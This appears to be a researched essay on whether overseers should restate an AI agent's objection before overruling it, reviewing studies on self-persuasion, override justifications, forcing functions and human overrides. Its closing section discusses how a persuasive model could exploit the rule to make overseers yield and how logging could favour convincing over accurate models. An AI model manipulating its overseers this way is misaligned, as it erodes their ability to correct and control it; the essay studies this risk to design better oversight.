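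*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* offers an explanation based on three further preregistered experiments with 2,884 participants. The technique improved accuracy on difficult questions and reduced it on easier ones. Van de Calseyde and Efendić, who devised the technique, had already reported in a 2020 conference poster that it did much worse when the true answer was near the end of the scale, such as a percentage close to 0 or 100. People whose first estimate is nearly right have little to gain from considering a contrary view, which can move them much further from the truth.

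The same could happen to an overseer. Dwelling on why the engineer's plan might fail is more likely to mislead her when the plan is sound for obvious reasons than when the question is close. The company can't solve this by letting her skip the restatement when a question seems easy, because the question will also seem easy to an engineer who wrongly thinks that a finished backup must work.

Police investigations are closer to the engineer's situation than quiz questions are, since an investigator who has settled on a suspect has something like a plan to defend. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 current and future German police officers the details of a real murder in the Netherlands, for which a court had convicted an innocent man. The officers made an initial assessment, then received new evidence that the man could hardly have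 reached the scene in time. Some had to list how this evidence contradicted their assessment, and others had to list how the evidence supported it. They then rated the man's guilt from 0 to 100.

Listing contradictions made no difference to the ratings. Each task was given to two groups of officers, one that began with the suspect and one that began with the evidence. The groups that listed contradictions gave the innocent man average scores of 44.0 and 44.7, and those that looked for support gave him 42.0 and 44.3. The case may have been a weak test, because readers in a pilot study were not clearly more suspicious of this man than of an unknown attacker, which left little bias to correct. Earlier studies of similar methods had mixed results. In one that Lenz and colleagues review, telling people to try to refute their own hypothesis reduced bias, but having them think of alternatives did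 not.

The instruction to look for contradictions did lead officers to propose more steps that would test their assumptions, such as asking the suspect's colleagues whether he had left straight after clocking out. This result is fragile, since it disappeared when the researchers excluded officers who had not followed the instructions properly. But it suggests that the restatement rule could lead the engineer to test the backup even if she still believes it works.

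### Coming to believe what one argues

Debating competitions are useful for studying self-persuasion because the organisers assign each team a side at random, so any resulting difference in beliefs between the two sides must come from the assignment. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions.

Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of travel without border checks. If true, this would help the side supporting the motion. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on a given side would win most of the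 parallel debates in other rooms. This measured how strong they thought that side's case was, separately from their own skill. Accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

Preparing a case was enough to change what debaters believed. On average, they rated facts as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true when the facts suited their assigned side (0.26 standard deviations). The gap in confidence about which side would win was 5.9 points (0.23 standard deviations). The researchers found no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities before the debate, and a small effect afterwards.

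An hour of debate did not remove the gap. For factual beliefs, it was 5.1 points after the debate. For confidence, it was 6.9 points before and 7.9 after at the online competitions where the researchers measured it both times. Debaters did learn from their opponents, as the number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, but this evidently did not make them give up their own side. An engineer could likewise restate an objection perfectly and remain just as sure of her plan.

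Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no statistically significant difference. A day later, the effect on factual beliefs was still 80% of its size just after the debate. More experienced debaters showed about half the usual effect on factual beliefs, but were as overconfident in their side as everyone else. All these effects are modest, averaging about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies.

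Schwardmann and colleagues could check the factual answers, so they could also test whether self-persuasion made people less accurate. The competitions' adjudicators, who had no side to argue, earned a 69.3% chance of winning the prize with their answers, compared with 65.6% for debaters with the smaller prize at stake. The adjudicators weren't chosen at random, so part of the difference may be because they knew more. Both groups would have done better by answering "50%" to every question, which would have given them a 75% chance under the scoring formula.

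Under the restatement rule, an engineer could persuade herself in either direction. She first writes a sentence or two on the agent's behalf, which might move her towards its view. She then argues for her own side by writing her reason for proceeding. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters persuaded themselves partly because they put more effort into arguments for their assigned side. An engineer who spends one minute on the objection and five on her defence could end up more certain than when she began, so limiting her reason to a single line would be sensible.

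The debaters started with no particular stake in either side, whereas the engineer already disagrees with the agent. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) studied people who argued against their own views. They randomly assigned 203 participants, mostly students, to prepare a case for either their own side or the opposite side of an issue such as abortion law. Some then debated a partner in an anonymous online chat, and others only wrote. To win a bonus, participants had to convince judges that they meant what they said, as in the ideological Turing test described earlier.

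People who argued against their own view moved towards the side they argued for. On a five-point scale, those who wrote for the opposite side shifted by 0.91 points and those who debated for it by 0.61. About two weeks later, the shifts were still 0.73 and 0.50. By then, writers who had argued the opposite side had still shifted 0.79 points more than writers who had argued their own. Among debaters, that difference had shrunk to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant.

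The researchers did not randomly assign people to write or debate, so these figures do not show that writing changes minds more than debating does. They held the debates in 2023 and early 2024, and the writing sessions in late 2024, shortly after the US presidential election. Only 50 participants took part in the writing sessions.

Participants whom the judges rated as having the better argument did not change their beliefs more than the others. If participants had changed their minds because they discovered good reasons, we might expect those with the best reasons to change most. The judges' verdicts were a crude measure of quality, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result suggests that writing a case can change people's beliefs regardless of how good the case is. If so, under the restatement rule, we couldn't tell from a certifier's approval whether the engineer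 had changed her mind, or whether she should have.

A larger experiment replaced the human debating partner with a chatbot. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, recruited 527 people in the United States. They had 469 of them discuss an issue such as postal voting with a chatbot that took the opposite side to the one the person had to argue. The other 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view (d = 0.20), which was the reverse of what the researchers expected.

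The chatbot gave people who defended their own view arguments against it, and gave people who argued for the other side arguments for what they already believed. This probably explains the result. The second group also reported understanding the other side less well at the time than people who had argued for it in an essay (d = 0.53), but few people wrote essays, so this comparison is imprecise.

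An engineer who simply argues with her agent, defending the migration while the agent gives reasons against it, is in the same position as the people whose views changed most. Letting her question the agent before she restates its objection may therefore do more to change her mind than the restatement does. Neither experiment could show whether this would improve her decision, because postal voting and abortion have no agreed right answer by which to judge whether people were right to change their minds.

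### "Why this might be wrong" or "why the AI thinks it is wrong"

People can become more open to an opposing view by producing arguments for it or by imagining themselves in an opponent's place. Doing both seems to work worse than producing arguments alone. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) found this in three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants, reported in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*.

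Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes two experiments. In one, 484 Reddit users expected to debate universal health care with a 22-year-old man from Ohio whose politics were the opposite of theirs. The researchers had invented him. Some participants listed reasons why someone might hold the opposite view. The rest first had to picture the man's life and feelings, then list reasons why he might hold it.

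Participants who only listed reasons moved 1.52 points towards the other side on a 100-point scale, while those who first pictured the man moved 0.39. In a similar experiment on universal basic income with 1,200 people, the shifts were 5.51 and 1.72 points. Catapano and colleagues argue that participants who took an opponent's perspective wrote arguments that appealed to the opponent's values. Because they did not share those values, the arguments persuaded them less.

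Another condition in the basic income experiment supports this explanation. Some participants imagined someone who disagreed with them on this issue but shared their general politics. They changed their minds even more than people who had only listed reasons.

The wording of the restatement rule could matter for the same reason. Asking the engineer to "state why this might be wrong" focuses her on problems with her own migration, as in her draft "We have a backup, but nobody has restored from it." Asking her to "state why the AI thinks it is wrong" focuses her on the agent, as in her draft "The agent thinks we have no backup," which describes somebody else's worry. That wording may also remind her that, unlike her, the agent has no deadline and won't be blamed for a delay.

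Nobody has tested these two wordings on an AI's objections. The effect may be weak in a case like this one, because the engineer wants to keep the customer records as much as the agent does. It could be stronger when an agent has an ethical objection, for instance to reading employees' private messages, and the overseer sees the agent's values as a setting the developer chose.

The engineer could answer "State why this might be wrong" without mentioning the objection. She might write that the new system could run out of disk space, which is a reasonable worry but leaves the backup untested. Asking "What problem has the agent found?" would keep her to the objection, but it assumes the agent is right. A more neutral prompt would be "According to this objection, what could go wrong with the migration, and why?" It keeps her attention on the database and still requires her to report the agent's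 reason.

### Restating an argument and inventing one

In most of these experiments, people had to invent the opposing arguments. The engineer only restates one she has received, which may affect her less. Zhu and colleagues summarise earlier research in which arguments that people produced themselves changed their attitudes more strongly and for longer than arguments they received. But this advantage shrinks as the arguments become harder to think of.

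Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared the two directly and found that received arguments worked better. Participants read about a fictitious study in which firefighters who took risks were more successful than cautious ones. The researchers then revealed that the study was made up. The analysis covers the 251 of 366 participants who still believed its finding to some extent.

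One group then had to write at least three arguments that cautious firefighters do better, with one example to start them off. Another group read three such arguments, and the researchers asked them to consider these and think of others. A third group learned about the tendency to cling to discredited beliefs, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table gives average opinions on a scale from 1 (caution makes firefighters more successful) to 7 (risk-taking makes them more successful), where 4 means no relationship.

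| | Before the false study | After learning it was false | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read three arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Learned about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Reading the arguments brought opinions back to roughly where they had started, while writing them moved opinions less than halfway back. Compared with the control group, reading had a very large effect (d = 1.36) and writing had a moderate one (d = 0.43). The researchers' arguments may have been better than the participants' own, since few people can readily think of three good points about firefighters and caution.

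The engineer's task combines parts of both exercises, since she receives an argument, as the readers did, and then has to write, as the writers did. Siebert and Siebert had no one restate an argument, so their experiment can't show whether doing so adds anything to careful reading. It does suggest that giving the engineer a specific objection is better than asking her to think of her own.

If restating an objection persuades people less than inventing arguments does, that might be an advantage, because the engineer's decision would depend more on whether the objection is good than on the effect of writing it out.

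### What a shift in belief does to the two kinds of error

Considering the opposite may work partly by shifting people's beliefs regardless of the evidence. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways this could happen. People who think about an alternative may split the difference between it and their first view, or they may become less certain and settle for an answer in the middle. Either response makes them more accurate if their first view was too extreme, but less accurate if it was right.

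The thousand cases worked out earlier from Berger and colleagues' data can illustrate the consequences, using invented percentages. Suppose restating the AI's view made people give way in 20% of the cases where they would otherwise have overruled it, whether or not the AI was right. A different procedure might make them give way in 40% of those cases when the AI was right and 5% when it was wrong.

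| | No restatement | Same shift for right and wrong | Larger shift when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful overrulings | 139 | 111 | 84 |
| Wrongful yieldings | 26 | 47 | 31 |
| Total errors | 165 | 158 | 115 |
| d′ (telling good advice from bad) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The uniform shift slightly reduces total errors, but people become worse at telling good advice from bad and yield to the AI when it is wrong nearly twice as often. The AI was right in 210 of the disagreements and wrong in 130. If those numbers had been reversed, the same shift would have raised total errors from 128 to 144.

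Something like this happened in an experiment on judging claims about Covid-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people advised by a single AI with people who heard two AIs debate. When the single adviser argued against people's existing beliefs, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people with initially mainstream views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. This group had been right about two-thirds of the time, so an adviser who contradicted them was usually arguing for the wrong answer, and it persuaded many of them. Hearing both sides raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%.

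An engineer who reads and restates a single objection is in some ways like the people with one adviser. But she also knows the case for her own plan, and her agent objects because it has found an untested backup, not because an experimenter assigned it a side. If the agent's objections are often wrong, though, the company needs evidence that restating them helps engineers notice their faults as well as their merits, and none of these experiments tested that.

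## What happens when people must stop and explain before overriding a machine?

No experiment seems to have tested whether people decide better when they must restate an AI's argument before rejecting it. The nearest evidence is about people who had to give their own reasons, or stop and think, before accepting or rejecting a machine's proposal.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Students on a data science course at a US university each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, then received eight suggestions for revising it from a language model. The researchers had designed four suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fake references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write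 a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and written reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. d′, the measure used earlier for Berger and colleagues' data, rises from about 0.49 to 1.31, so they became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to take it.

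Extra clicks alone made almost no difference. A third group of students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did. Almost the same share accepted them all in the group that had to decide on each one separately. A box asking the engineer to confirm her decision would probably do no better.

The written reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote things like "worth adding". Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true. More of them wrote that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it. Some students who accepted the flawed advice on structure repeated the AI's claim that it would make the proposal flow better, without asking whether the advice suited a proposal. They had restated part of the AI's case without evaluating it, which could also happen under a restatement rule.

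Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of writing reasons from that of spending longer on the task. Excluding students who accepted everything, those who gave reasons took a median of about five minutes, compared with two for the others. Asking for reasons may also have hinted that some of the suggestions were bad. These students mostly erred by accepting too much, whereas the rule is for an engineer who may be rejecting too much.

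### Reasons for overriding hospital alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with people who must explain why they are overriding a machine. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly, and may ask for a reason before letting them ignore a warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in their review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, that doctors ignore a great many of these warnings.

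*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Saudi Arabia where software produced 4.4 million medication alerts in 31 months. Doctors overrode 95% of them. For each override, they had to choose a reason from a menu, and could also type their own.

The most common choice, at 43%, was "Physician Approved Override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. Another 38% of overrides had the entry "No Overridden Reason Selected". Doctors typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

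Empty reasons did not necessarily mean bad decisions. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. Many of the alerts were trivial. About 80% were warnings about duplicate drugs, which could appear when a doctor combined tablets of different strengths to make up a single dose of warfarin. The pharmacists were much less happy with overrides of allergy warnings. They approved of 62% of those they sampled from one type of allergy alert and 43% from another. (They took similar numbers from most types of alert, however common each one was, so the 79% does not describe all 4.2 million overrides.)

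In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care and judged 158 of them, about a third, to be inappropriate. The most common reason, given in 44% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". That is a sensible response to many of these warnings, but a reviewer can't tell from the menu choice whether the doctor did the monitoring. Only 18 cases included a written explanation.

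A restatement would be harder to fake than a menu choice. A doctor can select "Physician Approved Override" without reading the alert but has to read it to describe the danger, and even a careless certifier would reject an entry like "Gjgfh". The number of alerts is a bigger problem than faking. At three minutes each, restating every alert that doctors overrode at the two Saudi hospitals would have taken about 210,000 hours, the full working time of some 45 doctors throughout the period. People would find ways around that much pointless writing, so the hospital evidence supports requiring restatements only for a short list of serious actions.

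### Reasons that colleagues will read

A trial on antibiotics, which used a narrower alert and a more public reason, had better results. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that the drugs can't treat. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to different combinations of three measures for 18 months. One measure, "accountable justification", required clinicians to explain in writing why they were prescribing the antibiotic.

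*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot of the same idea, describes how this worked. When a clinician began to prescribe an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guideline and prompted the clinician to justify the prescription in their own words. The text went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

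The pilot found no significant effect on prescribing for illnesses that never require antibiotics, but the larger trial did. Inappropriate prescribing fell from about 23% to 5% of visits in the practices that required a justification, and from 24% to 13% in the control practices. The researchers estimated that the requirement reduced inappropriate prescribing by an additional 7 percentage points.

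This is good evidence that a written reason can change what professionals do, but weaker evidence that it improves their judgment. The trial counted only visits where the guideline advised against antibiotics, and the alert stayed off for patients with chronic conditions that exempted them, so the machine's objection was almost always right. Clinicians would have produced the same result whether they had become more discerning or simply more obedient. A company that tested the restatement rule only on sound objections couldn't distinguish between the two either.

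The effect also faded once the requirement ended. Infection Control Today reports a follow-up a year later, with slightly different starting rates. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices where clinicians had previously had to justify it, and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that only the clinicians who had been shown how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers were still doing significantly better than the controls. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, the researchers suggested that the effect of the comparisons lasted because it did not depend on prompts in the medical record, and because doctors may have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. Engineers may likewise stop thinking about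 untested backups soon after their company drops the rule.

The trial could not show whether writing the justification mattered more than knowing that colleagues might read it. If the audience mattered more, a company should tell its engineers in advance that a colleague will read a sample of their restatements.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers of AI tools have mostly worried about people who accept too many of the AI's suggestions. Their remedy is the cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes users stop and think before they can continue. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which the magazine Communications of the ACM describes. About 200 people looked at photographs of meals online and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the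 time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. The others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice after a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

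When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers, though people with no AI did better still. Over all the questions, however, the forcing functions made almost no difference. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to the forcing functions also making people rely less on correct advice. It proposes treating a forcing function as a change in the effort required.

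That interpretation matters for the restatement rule, which adds effort to rejecting an AI's objection rather than to accepting its advice. Buçinca and colleagues' designs made it harder to take the AI's advice, and people took less of it, both good and bad. If the restatement rule also works mainly by adding effort, people will reject fewer objections, whether or not the objections are sound.

Later studies of forcing functions have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three other measures on 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities from images. A disclaimer,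 highlighting of uncertainty, and advice that left the answer implicit all reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

The content of a prompt may matter more than the delay it causes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it had produced. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to work out what would happen if one of its steps changed, and another group did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. Doing both seemed no better and possibly worse. Users nevertheless found the question about changing a step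 more helpful, so engineers' preferences would be a poor basis for choosing between versions of a rule.

The example of the untested backup fits this result quite well, because the agent's objection exposes an assumption in the engineer's plan. But under the rule she examines her own plan, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' participants examined the AI's.

An overseer could also discuss the disagreement with the AI before deciding. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asked people to predict whether applicants would get into a US graduate programme. Participants in one group rated how much each part of the application mattered, saw the AI's ratings, and argued with it about the differences. The AI could also revise its ratings, and moved them further towards the person's when the person's argument was strong and its own prediction was uncertain. Another group saw only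 the AI's prediction and an explanation. The researchers chose hard cases, on which the AI was right half the time.

| | AI explains | AI discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 29% | 32% |

Discussion improved decisions, but only because people followed less wrong advice. They rejected correct advice about as often as before, which is the mistake the restatement rule is meant to prevent. The experiment was small, with about 50 people in each group and four cases each. Still, it suggests that an engineer who questions her agent will get better at spotting a bad objection, which helps protect her from giving in to one.

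### How good are human overrides?

A rule that discourages overruling does more harm if people usually overrule for good reasons. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from American courts, where many judges see a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk before deciding on bail and are free to ignore it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

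The engineer who knows about the hosting company's disk copy is like the better judges. A reviewer couldn't tell this from her restatement of the agent's objection, but might be able to tell from her stated reason for overruling it, by checking whether it contains a fact the agent didn't have.

Other court evidence is more favourable to judges. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in which judges received a risk assessment in only some cases. The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse. Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A company has the same problem when an engineer gives way to the AI's objection, because nobody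 then finds out whether the migration would have worked.

Doctors did surprisingly well when given bad advice in a study of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, following the recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but the system did significantly worse on some kinds of complicated case. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complicated cases and asked them to choose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

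The AI's advice came in one of three forms, and each physician also decided one case without it.

| | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have if they had followed it. They also did better than physicians working alone, but that difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment instead, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. These similar treatments were much more likely to be optimal than less similar ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. One physician wrote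 that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone. The increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for an AI that objects, because "options to avoid" is the form of advice most like an objection, and it led to significantly worse decisions than a recommendation did. When the AI wrongly advised against good treatments, physicians chose them only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI, a case of wrongful yielding. Twenty-three of the physicians commented that they would rather be shown what to do. An agent should therefore say what it would do instead, as the engineer's agent does when it proposes a trial restore. A suggestion also gives the engineer something to adjust.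 For instance, she could restore only the largest table, which would take twenty minutes instead of two hours.

Direct recommendations can do harm in other settings. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the algorithm only attached a descriptive flag to the case.

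The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. People in the emergency study had no bias to correct, so a biased recommendation could only make their decisions worse, while the sepsis physicians had a lot of room to improve. The agent can also state the fact separately from its recommendation, saying first that nobody has restored from the backup and then that it would run a test. The engineer can then agree about the backup and still disagree about what to do.

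### When only overruling takes effort

Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University found across more than 100 studies that people avoid mental effort when they can. The rule requires writing only when an overseer overrules the AI, so an overseer with several objections to deal with before lunch might accept a few just to avoid the writing.

This is unlikely in the database case, because the engineer would lose two hours and miss a deadline by giving way, while the writing takes only three minutes. The danger is greatest when the overseer loses nothing by giving way. Suppose an agent objects to paying an invoice because the supplier's bank details have changed. The clerk can finish his work by holding the payment. If the new details are correct, he was wrong to give way, but it is the supplier who goes unpaid, and the clerk may never hear about it.

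A company can remove most of this imbalance by asking for the restatement whether or not the overseer overrules the AI. The overseer would restate the objection as soon as it arrived, before choosing whether to go ahead, so he would do that writing either way. He should also give a one-line reason for whichever choice he makes, since otherwise overruling would still take slightly more work.

Tao and colleagues' students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. This may be why they became more discriminating, rather than just more likely to accept or more likely to reject. That explanation is a guess, because the comparison group wrote nothing, and nobody appears to have compared requiring a reason for both choices with requiring one only for overruling.

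Having overseers write a sentence when they accept an objection also helps the company find the ones they were wrong to accept. Those mistakes usually leave no trace, whereas wrongly overruling an objection may end in a lost database, which people notice. If a clerk has written "Bank details changed, holding until the supplier confirms", a colleague can check a month later whether the details were correct, and the company can start to count how often its agents object for no good reason.

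The drawback is more writing, and the Saudi hospitals show how people respond when they have to explain too much. Restating an objection will be especially tiresome for an overseer who fully agrees with it. The extra sentence probably isn't worth requiring for routine actions. It makes most sense for actions already on the company's list of serious ones, and where giving way is easy for the overseer but bad for someone else.

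### A worked example

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often objections are right, how the rule changes the rates of wrongly overruling and wrongly accepting them, and how much harm each error does. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how these quantities combine.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's objections are right. Suppose also that the restatement rule reduces the share of right objections that overseers overrule from 40% to 25%, and the share of wrong ones from 70% to 60%. Overruling a right objection costs $10,000 on average, and yielding to a wrong one costs $2,000. Each restatement takes three minutes to write and costs $100, including the cost of the delay, the certifier and the later review.

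The rule stops overseers from wrongly overruling the AI in 0.30 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 4.5% of all objections, which saves an average of $450 per objection. It also makes them wrongly yield in another 0.70 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 7%, which costs an average of $140. Overseers must write a restatement whenever they set out to overrule, even if they then change their minds. They set out to overrule in 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 61% of cases, so restatements cost an average of $61 per objection. The net gain is 450 − 140 − 61 = $249 per objection.

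The rule could also make overseers much too willing to give way, perhaps because the agent argues well whether or not it is right. If they overrule only 30% of the wrong objections, the additional cases in which they wrongly give way cost $560 per objection, and the rule loses $171. The rule breaks even when overseers overrule about 42% of the wrong objections.

A third possibility is that the rule only makes overruling more tiresome. This would produce the uniform shift considered earlier, in which people accept the AI's objection in a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have overruled it.

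| Per objection | Better judgment | Effort alone | Too willing to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right objections overruled (40% without the rule) | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| Wrong objections overruled (70% without the rule) | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| Saved by fewer wrongful overrulings | $450 | $240 | $450 |
| Lost to more wrongful yieldings | $140 | $196 | $560 |
| Cost of restatements | $61 | $61 | $61 |
| Net result | +$249 | −$17 | −$171 |

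With these costs, a rule that works only by adding effort roughly breaks even. If a wrongful overruling cost $50,000 instead, the same shift would gain $943 per objection, even though nobody understood the objections any better. But a company in that position could get a similar effect from any inconvenience, such as a three-minute timer, and would do better to look for a procedure that also improves judgment.

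In general, let p be the share of objections that are right. Let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of right objections that overseers overrule without the rule and with it, and let b₀ and b₁ be the same for wrong objections. If O is the cost of a wrongful overruling, Y the cost of a wrongful yielding, R the cost of a restatement and r the share of objections that need one, the rule pays for itself when

p(a₀ − a₁)O > (1 − p)(b₀ − b₁)Y + rR.

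Asking overseers to restate every objection, including those they accept, raises r from 61% to 100% and adds $39 per objection. In the first column of the table, the rule causes overseers to yield wrongly seven more times per hundred objections. Preventing two of those seven errors would cover the cost of the extra writing, as long as overseers did not go back to overruling more of the correct objections.

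A company can time its restatements and estimate the cost of a lost database or a late migration. The four rates of overruling are harder to measure, and the company would need the kind of test described earlier, with planted objections and a comparison group. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to argue with their users routinely, but in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* they say that researchers still need to find out whether checking a system's arguments saves time and whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors.

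The share of objections that are right also varies between agents. With the other numbers as in the first column, the rule is worthwhile only if that share is above about 16%. Overseers shouldn't have to restate an agent's objections until they are right more often than that.

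## Could a persuasive model exploit the procedure?

In the worked example, the restatement rule did more harm than good when overseers became too willing to give way. A model that argues well could make overseers too willing to give way, and the rule might help it do so.

The rule makes the overseer consider the model's objection, whereas without it she could click past any warning, however well written. It also makes her restate the model's argument, and people who produce arguments for a position tend to move towards it even when the arguments are bad. Over time, the rule may also reward persuasiveness. The log records which objections succeed, so a company that prefers models whose objections its engineers accept will end up favouring convincing models over accurate ones, even if nobody intends it.

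### How persuasive language models are

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of people agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage over humans.

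*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in this result. The corrected difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), which weakens the evidence that models persuade by tailoring arguments to their audience.

In a much larger study, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models, most of which tried to win them over to a set position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that tailoring the arguments moved opinions by only an extra 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Supplying facts, or things that sounded like facts, had a larger effect. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques that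 work between people, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less effective than just telling the model to be persuasive.

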